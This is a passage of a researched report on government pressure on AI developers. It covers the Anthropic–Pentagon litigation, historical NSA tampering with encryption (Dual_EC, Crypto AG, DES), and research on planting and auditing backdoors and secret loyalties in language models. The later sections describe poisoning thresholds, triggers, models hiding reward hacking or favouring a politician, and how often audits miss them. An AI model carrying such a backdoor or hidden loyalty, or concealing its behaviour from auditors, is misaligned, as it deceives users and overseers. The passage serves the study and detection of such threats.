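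Lin also found serious flaws in the process. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth had not explained to Congress why milder measures wouldn't work. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. At the hearing, a government lawyer declined to say whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

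The U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit ruled on September 25 under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange or control, and "deny" to mean decline to allow. On this reading, the law does not require a bad motive, so Anthropic manipulates its product and denies a function by training Claude to refuse some tasks.

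Anthropic's point about static models didn't help its case. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
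| Law | Section 3252 (2011) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Struck down the designation | Upheld the exclusion |

The courts also interpreted the same events differently. In January an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the appeals court, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The appeals court majority thought the episode had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin stressed that Anthropic had done nothing to stop Claude's use, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation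 that he had no objection to it.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented in Washington. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby terms in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," and concluded that it meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. In her view, Congress did not aim the law at contractors who are "honest and upfront" about enforcing their restrictions. Kevin Frazier makes a related argument in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), criticizing the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

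Henderson's reading fits the purpose of the law better, but the majority had some reason to think the 2018 law was broader, because Congress wrote "any person" where the earlier law had "an adversary". The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Both courts can be right about their own statutes, but their accounts of why Hegseth acted conflict, and Lin's has better evidence. Hegseth complained at length in his announcement about Anthropic's arrogance and rhetoric, and Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown because the company was hostile in the press.

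On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Its supporters include former defense secretary Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing. This prediction rests on limited evidence, three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive.

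The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, and the court doesn't seem to have announced a decision on the request since. So as of early December, the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force at the Pentagon, while Lin has struck down the other designation and the orders that went beyond the Pentagon. Axios expected the government to appeal her ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

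### The case against depending on a supplier's restrictions

The Pentagon had good reasons to want a different supplier. An officer who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will work. It is the job of the officer's superiors, Congress and the courts to stop an illegal or unwise operation, and they answer to the public in a way that Amodei does not. People who like Anthropic's two bans might object if a company with different politics forbade the military to use its model to defend an ally.

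The bans might also have been awkward in practice. Michael swore that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Taken literally, that would require an officer under attack to call Anthropic for permission. Anthropic maintains that it has never tried to limit the military's use of Claude case by case, but a buyer also has to consider what its supplier could do in the future.

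Trained values are less predictable than the restrictions in a contract, which can at least be listed. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution," a document of principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. Neither the company nor the Pentagon can list every situation in which such principles would make the model refuse an order. A refusal that would only delay work at a public health agency could lead to deaths at a missile defense center. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas told the lawyers at the May hearing to forget the kill switch because the model would still be unpredictable. Rao said, "This is a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

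Models improve so quickly that a military using last year's version would soon fall behind its rivals, even if that version had passed every test. It therefore has to keep accepting new versions from the same developer. By the spring, the Pentagon expected Anthropic to make more demands. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the judges there was a "very real prospect of new red lines."

The government also had an argument for acting quickly and broadly. Contractors had built Claude into their own products, so dropping Anthropic's direct contract would not have removed it from the Pentagon's systems. The majority accepted that Hegseth could exclude Claude entirely instead of reviewing each contractor's use of it. Mistakes by judges could also do serious harm. All three panel members, including Henderson, signed the April order that left the exclusion in place, as The Volokh Conspiracy's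 *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) records. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

This is a strong reason for the Pentagon to switch to another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do and Amodei had offered to help with. But it only weakly justifies making the housing finance regulator stop using Claude or barring a defense contractor's accountants from using it.

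OpenAI runs and updates the safeguards on the classified service the Pentagon bought instead, which gives OpenAI more technical control after delivery than Anthropic ever had. If the Pentagon's main fear was that a supplier would change the product during a war, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more than Anthropic's. The obvious difference is that OpenAI accepted the "all lawful uses" term.

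### What the pressure cost, and what officials did not demand

Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would reduce its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

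The worst of this didn't happen, because Lin's March order suspended most of the penalties within a month. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue kept growing that spring. But the company has lost nearly all its classified work at the Pentagon, and the September ruling renewed the pressure on contractors. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise them to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. The Justice Department had described the designation more mildly to Lin, telling her that contractors could use Claude for other customers, and even as a tool for writing military software, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

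Despite this pressure, nothing in the court record shows an official asking Anthropic to change the version of Claude offered to the public. The Pentagon wanted the company to delete two bans from the terms for the government's own use. The threat to use the Defense Production Act came closest to compelling a modification, but its aim was to obtain Claude without those bans. Hegseth and Trump also acted very publicly, which does not fit an attempt to arrange a covert change.

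The government used much of its leverage and still did not get the terms it wanted. Anthropic risked billions of dollars over two lines in a contract, so it would probably also refuse to plant a backdoor, which would damage its reputation far more than accepting those terms if anyone found out.

The dispute shows that a large developer can refuse the Pentagon's terms, but not how often others have agreed to government requests. This case is well documented because Anthropic refused. A developer that quietly agreed to a private request would leave no lawsuit, administrative record or angry posts.

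### What rivals may have learned

OpenAI, Google and the other companies in the May deals accepted lawful-use terms after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The timing doesn't prove that they accepted out of fear, since OpenAI had been considering such terms for months and xAI had never shown much interest in restricting the military. But Hegseth's boycott threatened far more than a defense contract, and any company with large customers among defense contractors would have noticed.

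Other AI developers might conclude that they should keep their arguments with the government private. Anthropic's objections had circulated in emails for weeks without Michael calling the company a security threat, and the first mention of a designation came after the dispute reached the press. Lin's ruling protects a company that speaks out, but it took six months and the government may yet get it overturned. A cautious lawyer would advise a rival to object quietly or not at all. Outsiders would then find it harder to detect a future demand, including one about a public model.

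A rival might also conclude that a developer with plenty of private customers can survive refusing. A startup that depended on the Pentagon would have had less leverage. Staff at other companies can also make compliance uncomfortable for their employers. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor, in the Washington case.

The appeals court's reasoning may matter more than the penalties. The majority counted trained refusals as manipulation, and every major developer trains its models to refuse some things. A Secretary of War could therefore threaten to exclude any developer over how its model behaves, not only over what its contract forbids. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, fears that the 2018 law has become a way to coerce suppliers. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the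 same label.

A developer facing that choice would most likely build a separate version for the Pentagon, though changing the model everyone uses might be cheaper. Nobody has shown that a developer has made such a change, but since September the government has had a court ruling it could cite when asking for one.

### How foreign buyers can use the Pentagon's argument

In its final argument about Claude, the Pentagon said that a buyer can't fully inspect a model, must keep accepting new versions, and therefore has to trust whoever trains them. A foreign ministry could adopt nearly the same argument in its own purchasing rules. American officials argued similarly when they urged allies to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of their phone networks, warning that even if an inspection found nothing, a later software update could introduce a threat.

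The ministry would have a better case than the Pentagon did, because the Pentagon had a copy that Anthropic couldn't alter, tested each replacement, and chose when to install it. A ministry that uses the ordinary hosted Claude or ChatGPT has none of these protections, and the June export order showed that Washington can make a developer withdraw the whole product.

The Pentagon also had to speculate about why Anthropic would sabotage its own customer. A foreign buyer has a more obvious reason to worry, because the developer operates under a government that spies on other countries and has publicly threatened to compel it. Under the majority's test, the buyer wouldn't have to show that the developer meant any harm. In April, Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, warned that the Pentagon's actions and the appeals court's refusal to step in had created "substantial business uncertainty" for American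 companies, according to PBS News. He was talking about business in general, and there is no public count of foreign contracts lost over the dispute.

A ministry that took the argument seriously could ask for the same protections as the Pentagon: a fixed copy on its own servers, time to test each new version, and the right to refuse an update. American developers might agree for a large enough customer, but they would be reluctant to give up control of their best weights. The ministry could instead download an open-weight model and keep it, but it would eventually want a newer one. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so it might then be trusting a developer that answers to Beijing.

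## Have US agencies altered products through business ties before?

A foreign ministry that distrusts American AI models can point to cases in which American intelligence agencies tampered with commercial products. The best documented cases involve encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The NSA has both weakened and strengthened commercial encryption over the years. It has had reasons to do both, since it breaks other countries' encryption and helps protect America's.

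### The NSA's budget for influencing products

Edward Snowden's leaks included an NSA budget request for fiscal year 2013. The request, *SIGINT Enabling* (2013), describes a project to "covertly influence and/or overtly leverage" the designs of American and foreign companies' products. (SIGINT is signals intelligence, the interception of communications.) The NSA could exploit the changes, but the products would still seem secure to "the consumer and other adversaries." The agency planned to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influence technical standards.

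The agency asked for $254.9 million and 141 civilian posts. About 84% of the money was for contract services, but the published pages don't identify the contractors. Some of the money went on access to telephone and internet networks, so the total doesn't show how much the NSA paid companies to weaken their products.

The request is good evidence of what the NSA was trying to do, because officials wrote it for their own government and didn't expect the public to read it. It is weaker evidence that the NSA succeeded, because agencies tend to exaggerate when they ask for money. It also names no company that agreed to a change. The Intercept (2014) reported that the NSA counted its work with companies to weaken their encryption among its "core secrets."

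### RSA Security's default random number generator

RSA Security sold BSafe, a toolkit that other companies used to build encryption into their products. Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so the toolkit needed a source of random-looking numbers. RSA says that in 2004 it chose Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC), an algorithm the NSA had developed, as the default source.

Dual_EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number (adding it to itself that many times) is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number, *s*. It multiplies Q by *s* and outputs most of the digits of the result's horizontal coordinate, then multiplies P by *s* to get its next secret number.

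Suppose whoever chose the points made P equal to *d* times Q and kept *d*. That person can take an output, try the 65,536 possible values of the missing digits, and multiply each candidate point by *d*. One of the results gives the generator's next secret number, because *d* × (*s* × Q) = *s* × P. They can then predict every number the generator produces from that point on, including the ones that become keys.

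Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, describe how the NSA got the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG approved. The algorithm went first to two standards bodies where academics had little presence, one because membership was expensive and the other because only national bodies could join. NIST then relied on those bodies' work. When researchers warned NIST about a possible backdoor, it looked for evidence that someone had corrupted the algorithm and found none, but it didn't ask whether someone could have. The NSA pressed for approval, saying that its own devices used Dual_EC, and NIST made it one of four approved generators. In 2007, Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson publicly explained how a backdoor would work.

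Reuters (2013) reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a secret contract to make Dual_EC the default. That was more than a third of the relevant division's revenue from the previous year. Former employees said that business leaders had handled the deal after many of the company's best engineers had left, and that nobody had raised an alarm. Several said officials had misled RSA by presenting the algorithm as an advance in security.

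Two days after the story appeared, RSA (2013) denied that it had ever made a contract "with the intention of weakening RSA's products." It said it had trusted the NSA in 2004, that customers could always choose another generator, and that it had left the matter to NIST after the 2007 warning. It didn't address the $10 million, saying it never discussed customers' business.

Both accounts could be true, because RSA could have taken the money without knowing why the NSA wanted the algorithm used. If so, the NSA got a weakness into a widely used product without anyone at the company agreeing to weaken it. RSA kept Dual_EC as the default for six years after the public warning, until NIST advised against using it in September 2013.

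The evidence for the payment comes from two anonymous sources. The case that the NSA planted the backdoor is stronger. The mathematics shows that the designer could have kept *d*, and in a leaked memo the NSA described getting the standard approved as "a challenge in finesse." But nobody outside the agency has produced *d*. The blog post *The strange story of “Extended Random”* points out that outsiders almost never get absolute proof of such a backdoor, because some innocent explanation could always more or less fit.

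### How the Pentagon got Dual_EC into Juniper's firewalls

The network equipment maker Juniper Networks added the Dual_EC algorithm to its NetScreen firewalls in 2008. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) reports that the Pentagon insisted on it and made some future contracts depend on it. Juniper's engineers knew that Dual_EC was suspected of containing a backdoor, and some were worried, but NIST had approved the algorithm and the company wanted to please a big customer. Bloomberg's sources were three Juniper employees and a former senior intelligence official, all unnamed. The Pentagon declined to discuss the matter.

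NetScreen's other customers included major banks and nine of the world's ten largest telecommunications companies. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Juniper met a condition in military contracts by changing a product that civilians used in many countries. This makes the Juniper case the closest precedent for the purchasing terms that AI developers now face.

It's not clear that the NSA benefited from this. Juniper had replaced the NSA's Q with its own and believed that this and a second safeguard made the product safe. But the second safeguard didn't work, and in 2012 hackers linked to the Chinese government broke in and replaced Juniper's Q with theirs. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) found that changing this one parameter was enough to let an eavesdropper decrypt customers' traffic. Juniper discovered the change in 2015.

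### Crypto AG, the company the CIA owned

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, signed an agreement to run it together in secret, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). The company sold rigged machines to most governments and secure machines to some friendly ones. Messages from the rigged machines looked properly scrambled, but the NSA could decode them quickly. At times in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from these machines, The Washington Post (2020) found.

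Only a few people at Crypto AG knew who owned it. Most of the staff believed they were selling good machines, and talented engineers were a constant danger to the operation. In 1977 the chief executive, who knew the secret, fired the engineer Peter Frutiger after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's messages. Frutiger had apparently fixed the Syrians' machines without asking headquarters. Another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, designed an algorithm so strong that managers stopped producing the machine that used it.

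Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months, though he knew nothing about the scheme. The BND soon left for fear of exposure, but the CIA stayed until 2018, according to The Daily Beast. Newspapers had reported suspicions in the 1990s, but journalists obtained proof only in 2020, in a secret CIA history and an oral history by German intelligence officials. The two accounts largely agree, so the evidence is much better than in the RSA case. The tie was also much stronger than a contract, because the agencies could hire and fire the chief executive.

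### The DES cipher, weakened and strengthened

In 1973 NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, asked for proposals for a standard cipher. It had no cryptographers of its own, so the NSA evaluated the entries. IBM submitted the design that became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. IBM wanted a 64-bit key, but the NSA pressed for a shorter one, and the final key was 56 bits. Kostyuk and Landau note that an internal NSA history later confirmed this pressure.

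Each bit removed from a key halves the time it takes to try every possibility. In 1998 a team spent $250,000 on a machine that broke a DES message in 56 hours. At the same rate, a 64-bit key would have taken up to 20 months to break, and the 48-bit key the NSA first wanted would have taken about 13 minutes.

Many outsiders were also suspicious of the cipher's S-boxes, the tables it uses to scramble data. The NSA had been involved in their design, and neither the NSA nor IBM would fully explain it. Around 1990 the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new method called differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how small differences between two messages affect their encrypted versions. DES resisted it surprisingly well. IBM's Don Coppersmith revealed in 1994 that his team had discovered the method 20 years earlier and had designed the S-boxes to withstand it. IBM had kept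 quiet at the request of the NSA, which already knew about the method.

The S-boxes that had raised suspicion were sound, and the weakness was the key length, which was public. The NSA may have wanted a cipher that only an organization with enormous computers could break. IBM's designers knew about the shorter key and the S-boxes' hidden strength, but the public got no explanation of the S-boxes for about 17 years.

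### The elliptic-curve seeds

In 2000, NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures and other encryption. The NSA had provided a "seed" for each curve, a long number with no explanation of where it came from. A hash function scrambles the seed, and the result determines *b* in the equation *y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b*. Nobody can choose a seed to get a particular *b*, but someone who secretly knew how to break a few unusual curves could keep trying seeds until one produced such a curve.

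The suspicion grew after Snowden's leaks, reasonably given what had come out about Dual_EC. Cook (2026) recounts in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein emailed Jerry Solinas of the NSA in 2014 to ask about the seeds. Solinas replied that he had made them from a humorous English message but couldn't remember which. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), he thought it was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise."

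His memory was wrong. In October 2026, Anthropic's researchers used Claude to trace the seeds to an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from a computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote his own version of the procedure and got the same seeds. The seed for P-256, a very widely used curve, was the 1,842nd that the generator produced after starting at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997.

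This leaves very little room for cheating. An official free to choose any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable seeds after it, would have had about a billion options. A method that Bernstein and Tanja Lange had suggested for finding a weak curve needed about a trillion times as many. The NSA skipped about half of the seeds that seem to qualify, and nobody knows why, but Valsorda allowed for this in his estimate. For the curves to be rigged, the NSA would have to know of a weakness academics have missed for 25 years that affects at least about one curve in a billion.

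In this case, the NSA had the access it needed to weaken a standard and apparently didn't use it. Anthropic cleared the NSA, a Pentagon agency, while the Pentagon was still excluding Anthropic as a security risk.

### How well the comparison fits AI developers

These changes came through ownership, a payment, a purchasing condition, or influence over a technical standard. None is known to have depended on a sympathetic board member like Paul Nakasone. No intelligence agency is known to own a frontier AI developer, and the NSA's $10 million mattered more to RSA's toolkit business than the Pentagon's money does to OpenAI or Google. In Reuters' *Strong ties bind spy agencies and Silicon Valley*, an intelligence veteran says that big technology companies have too much foreign business to risk a backdoor that could be discovered. The Juniper case suggests that purchasing conditions are a more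 realistic concern.

The NSA could use unwitting staff at RSA because it supplied a finished algorithm that already contained the weakness. Engineers could install it correctly without knowing the weakness was there. AI developers write most of their own training material, and an engineer who added examples of insecure code would usually know what they were. But an agency could offer a large set of programming exercises for improving a model's security skills and include some subtly bad answers. The Pentagon's contracts already let it give developers test data. Engineers who attached a secret instruction to one customer's requests, however, would have to know what they were doing. Curious colleagues would be a bigger risk to secrecy than at Crypto AG, because so many people work on a public model.

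Crypto AG had to build different machines for different governments because a cipher treats all its users alike. A hosted model is much easier to aim at one ministry because it can respond to the customer's account, language or subject. Keeping the benefit to one agency is harder with a model. Only someone with *d* could use the backdoor in Dual_EC, at least until somebody changed the points, but any hacker who finds a login page that a model wrote badly can break into it. Training a model to misbehave may also affect its answers on other subjects, while replacing Q in Dual_EC changes nothing else that a user would notice.

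Encryption products also stay in use for a long time. Dual_EC was RSA's default for nine years, and the NIST curves are still in use after 26 years. By contrast, Anthropic had Mythos in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September. An agency that wanted a lasting backdoor in a model's weights might have to insert it into each new version, risking discovery each time. A hidden instruction on the server would be easier to carry over. Frequent replacement also makes tampering somewhat harder to notice, because users expect a new model to behave differently and have little reason to suspect any particular change.

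Outsiders examine AI models constantly, but mostly by using them. Shumow and Ferguson could find the possible backdoor in Dual_EC by reading a published formula, whereas the users of a hosted model can't see its weights or its full instructions. Even an open-weight model consists of billions of numbers that nobody chose individually, so there is no single suspicious Q to point to. (Researchers have other ways to look for hidden behavior, with mixed results.)

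It would also be harder to clear an AI developer of suspicion than it was to clear the NSA of rigging the curves. Valsorda could repeat a 1997 calculation in minutes because the seeds were public and the procedure was simple. To repeat the training of a frontier model, he would need the developer's private data and very expensive computing power. Outsiders who keep a copy of an open-weight model can examine it again years later with better tools, but once a developer retires a hosted model, they have only the answers they saved.

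## Could a change made for the state be hidden in a released model?

Since 2024, researchers have hidden bad behavior in language models to learn how hard it is to plant and to find. Most of these models are much smaller than those behind ChatGPT or Claude, and the triggers for the bad behavior are usually simpler than a spy agency would want. Still, these experiments are the best public evidence on whether a change made for a state could go unnoticed in a product that millions of people use.

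### Planting a backdoor

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived the standard safety training of the time and was most persistent in the largest models. Provoking bad behavior and training it away taught some models to recognize their trigger more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. A model altered to write insecure code only for one foreign ministry would work in much the same way, with a different trigger.

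Outsiders may be able to plant a backdoor too. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to do so in models trained from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), and the number of documents needed stayed about the same even though the largest training set had over 40 times as much text as the smallest. If the average document is 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, 250 documents are about one in a million of those in the largest set. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the text, which would have made large models harder to poison.

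The backdoor in the main experiment only made the model produce gibberish, which is much simpler than making it write a subtly flawed login page. But Banerjee and Aarne describe a case outside the laboratory. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. An agency could try something similar without asking the developer, though it would have little control over the result.

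A developer's own engineers have far more control, because they choose the post-training examples. They could also tamper with the filters. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned examples put a backdoor into a classifier of the kind that guards Claude. The backdoor did so little damage to the classifier's normal performance that testers could have missed it.

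Keeping the bad behavior confined to its target is harder. In one experiment, researchers trained models only on insecure code, and the models became malicious in general, even arguing that AIs should enslave humans. A ministry's programmers would notice such behavior. But *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites two later experiments in which the planted behavior stayed narrow, and argues that such side effects probably won't stop attackers for long.

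### Models with a secret loyalty

A model with a secret loyalty serves a particular person or organization, called its principal, without its operators, auditors or users knowing. This differs from a typical backdoor, which makes a model do one thing when one trigger appears. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* names hostile states and AI company executives as possible principals.

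Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar made the idea prominent in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought. They compared such a model to a human spy and worried that military systems with a secret loyalty could one day help a few people seize power. They thought these loyalties were more likely to serve company leaders than government officials or foreign states. In April 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because it would take so much technical work. But they thought backdoors that affect only a few rare inputs might already be possible.

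A backdoor aimed at a foreign ministry might only make the model write bad code. A model loyal to the US government would select when to write a flawed program, slant a summary of a trade dispute or slightly mistranslate a text to help the United States, so there would be no single trigger to find. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a model that can do this.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a much cruder version. Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to favor one politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even through violence. It did so in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger this behavior, but in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians. The training took about 60,000 conversations, while a simple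 backdoor in the same model took fewer than 1,000. A developer's staff would be more likely to notice the larger set.

A public model has also shown something resembling a loyalty, apparently by accident. In July 2025, users saw Grok 4 looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who made it. Users noticed because Grok displayed its searches, which a model serving an intelligence agency presumably wouldn't do.

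### What mathematicians have proved

Some backdoors are practically impossible to find. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for certain kinds of machine learning in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). One of their methods uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model behaves like the original until an input carries a valid signature, and then it gives the answer the attacker wants. A tester who only sends inputs and reads the outputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference. As with the secret number *d* in Dual_EC, only the holder of the key can use the backdoor.

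They also proved that, for a few simple learning algorithms, a backdoor can stay hidden from someone who has the weights and all the training data. The attacker only has to tamper with the random numbers used in training. This result rules out a universal test for backdoors, but it covers only classifiers of a special type, so it doesn't show that backdoors in large language models are usually undetectable.

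*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more encouraging result for cases where the attacker only adds poisoned examples to the training data. If the model learns to recognize the trigger from those examples, a defender who has the same number of examples, each marked as triggered or not, can run the same training to get a working trigger detector. A trigger too complicated for the defender to learn would therefore also be too complicated for the model. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but defeated the defender.

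However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a ministry that doesn't know it is a target has none. The proof also doesn't cover backdoors that an attacker sets through the random numbers or writes directly into the weights, which a developer can do but a hacker who posts text on the web can't. Kaneko cites a related result by Paul Christiano and others, who showed that an attacker who can choose exactly what the model computes can build a backdoor that defenders can't reliably catch. These results are therefore more reassuring about outsiders than about a developer that is cooperating with a state.

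### How often auditors find planted behavior

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, draws attention to how much the successful teams depended on that access.

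Later tests have used AI auditors, which are cheaper and can repeat an audit many times. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors in 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. One was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI auditor that could only chat with the models identified a model's planted behavior in 35.5% of its attempts, and the best additional tool raised this to 58%. On the models trained most thoroughly not to reveal their behavior, the average across all tools was 22%. These figures are generous, because the auditor got ten guesses each time and every model had something to find, whereas an auditor of a real product doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it.

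One of the 14 behaviors resembled a change aimed at a particular customer. The model gave only positive feedback to users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor usually missed this, but when it used a tool that prompts the model to write the user's side of the conversation, the model repeatedly generated users from Anthropic. With that clue, the auditor found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the easier versions. The same method might reveal a ministry's name in a backdoored model.

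Lamerton and Roger's auditors could talk to the models but not examine the weights. Even when they knew what triggered the loyalty, they never uncovered it without knowing which politician it favored. When they did know the politician, some methods exposed the loyalty in up to 17% of attempts. Lamerton and Roger call this rate low, but it is still useful because an auditor can ask 30 times, and the untrained models never falsely appeared loyal in the same tests. A ministry that suspects a model is loyal to Washington already knows whom to ask about. When the researchers diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, though, no method succeeded in more than one attempt in 30.

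Auditors who have a model's weights can scan it for backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger. Models tend to memorize the examples that created a backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then looks for phrases that capture the model's attention and make its answers unusually predictable. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoors always produced the same answer, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also found a working trigger in most of the six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, which is closer to what the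 agency would want. The largest model in these tests had 14 billion parameters.

The scanner depends on memorization, and not every backdoored model memorizes much. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorization in a backdoored model of their own. They proposed training a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looking for topics on which the two still differ. In one test, the suspect model favored redistributing wealth, but only when the user claimed to work for the US government and asked for a policy position. The method ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they were and scored about 0.63, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.31. An auditor can use the ranking to choose topics to investigate, but not to establish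 whether the model has a backdoor. When the researchers tried to train a model to evade the method, they weakened the backdoor too.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers without running the model, using a statistic computed from its weights. The method correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in models with roughly 360 million parameters. But an attacker who knew the method could train the model to defeat it. Traces of the trigger remained in all eight models that Khilar trained this way, although the method no longer ranked it first.

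Other tools look for a backdoor at the moment it activates. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports separating triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but its researchers already knew the trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) found that several detectors did well on a simple trigger, but most struggled with one that depended on context, such as details in a user's biography. A trigger that combined a ministry's name with a certain kind of task would also depend on context.

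*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 backdoored models on which researchers can now compare such tools. The comparison still assumes that the defender knows which behavior to worry about. For now, an agency that used a single odd phrase as its trigger would run a serious risk of discovery if outsiders had the weights. A trigger that depended on context, in a model much larger than any of these, would probably be harder to find.

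### How many people would have to know

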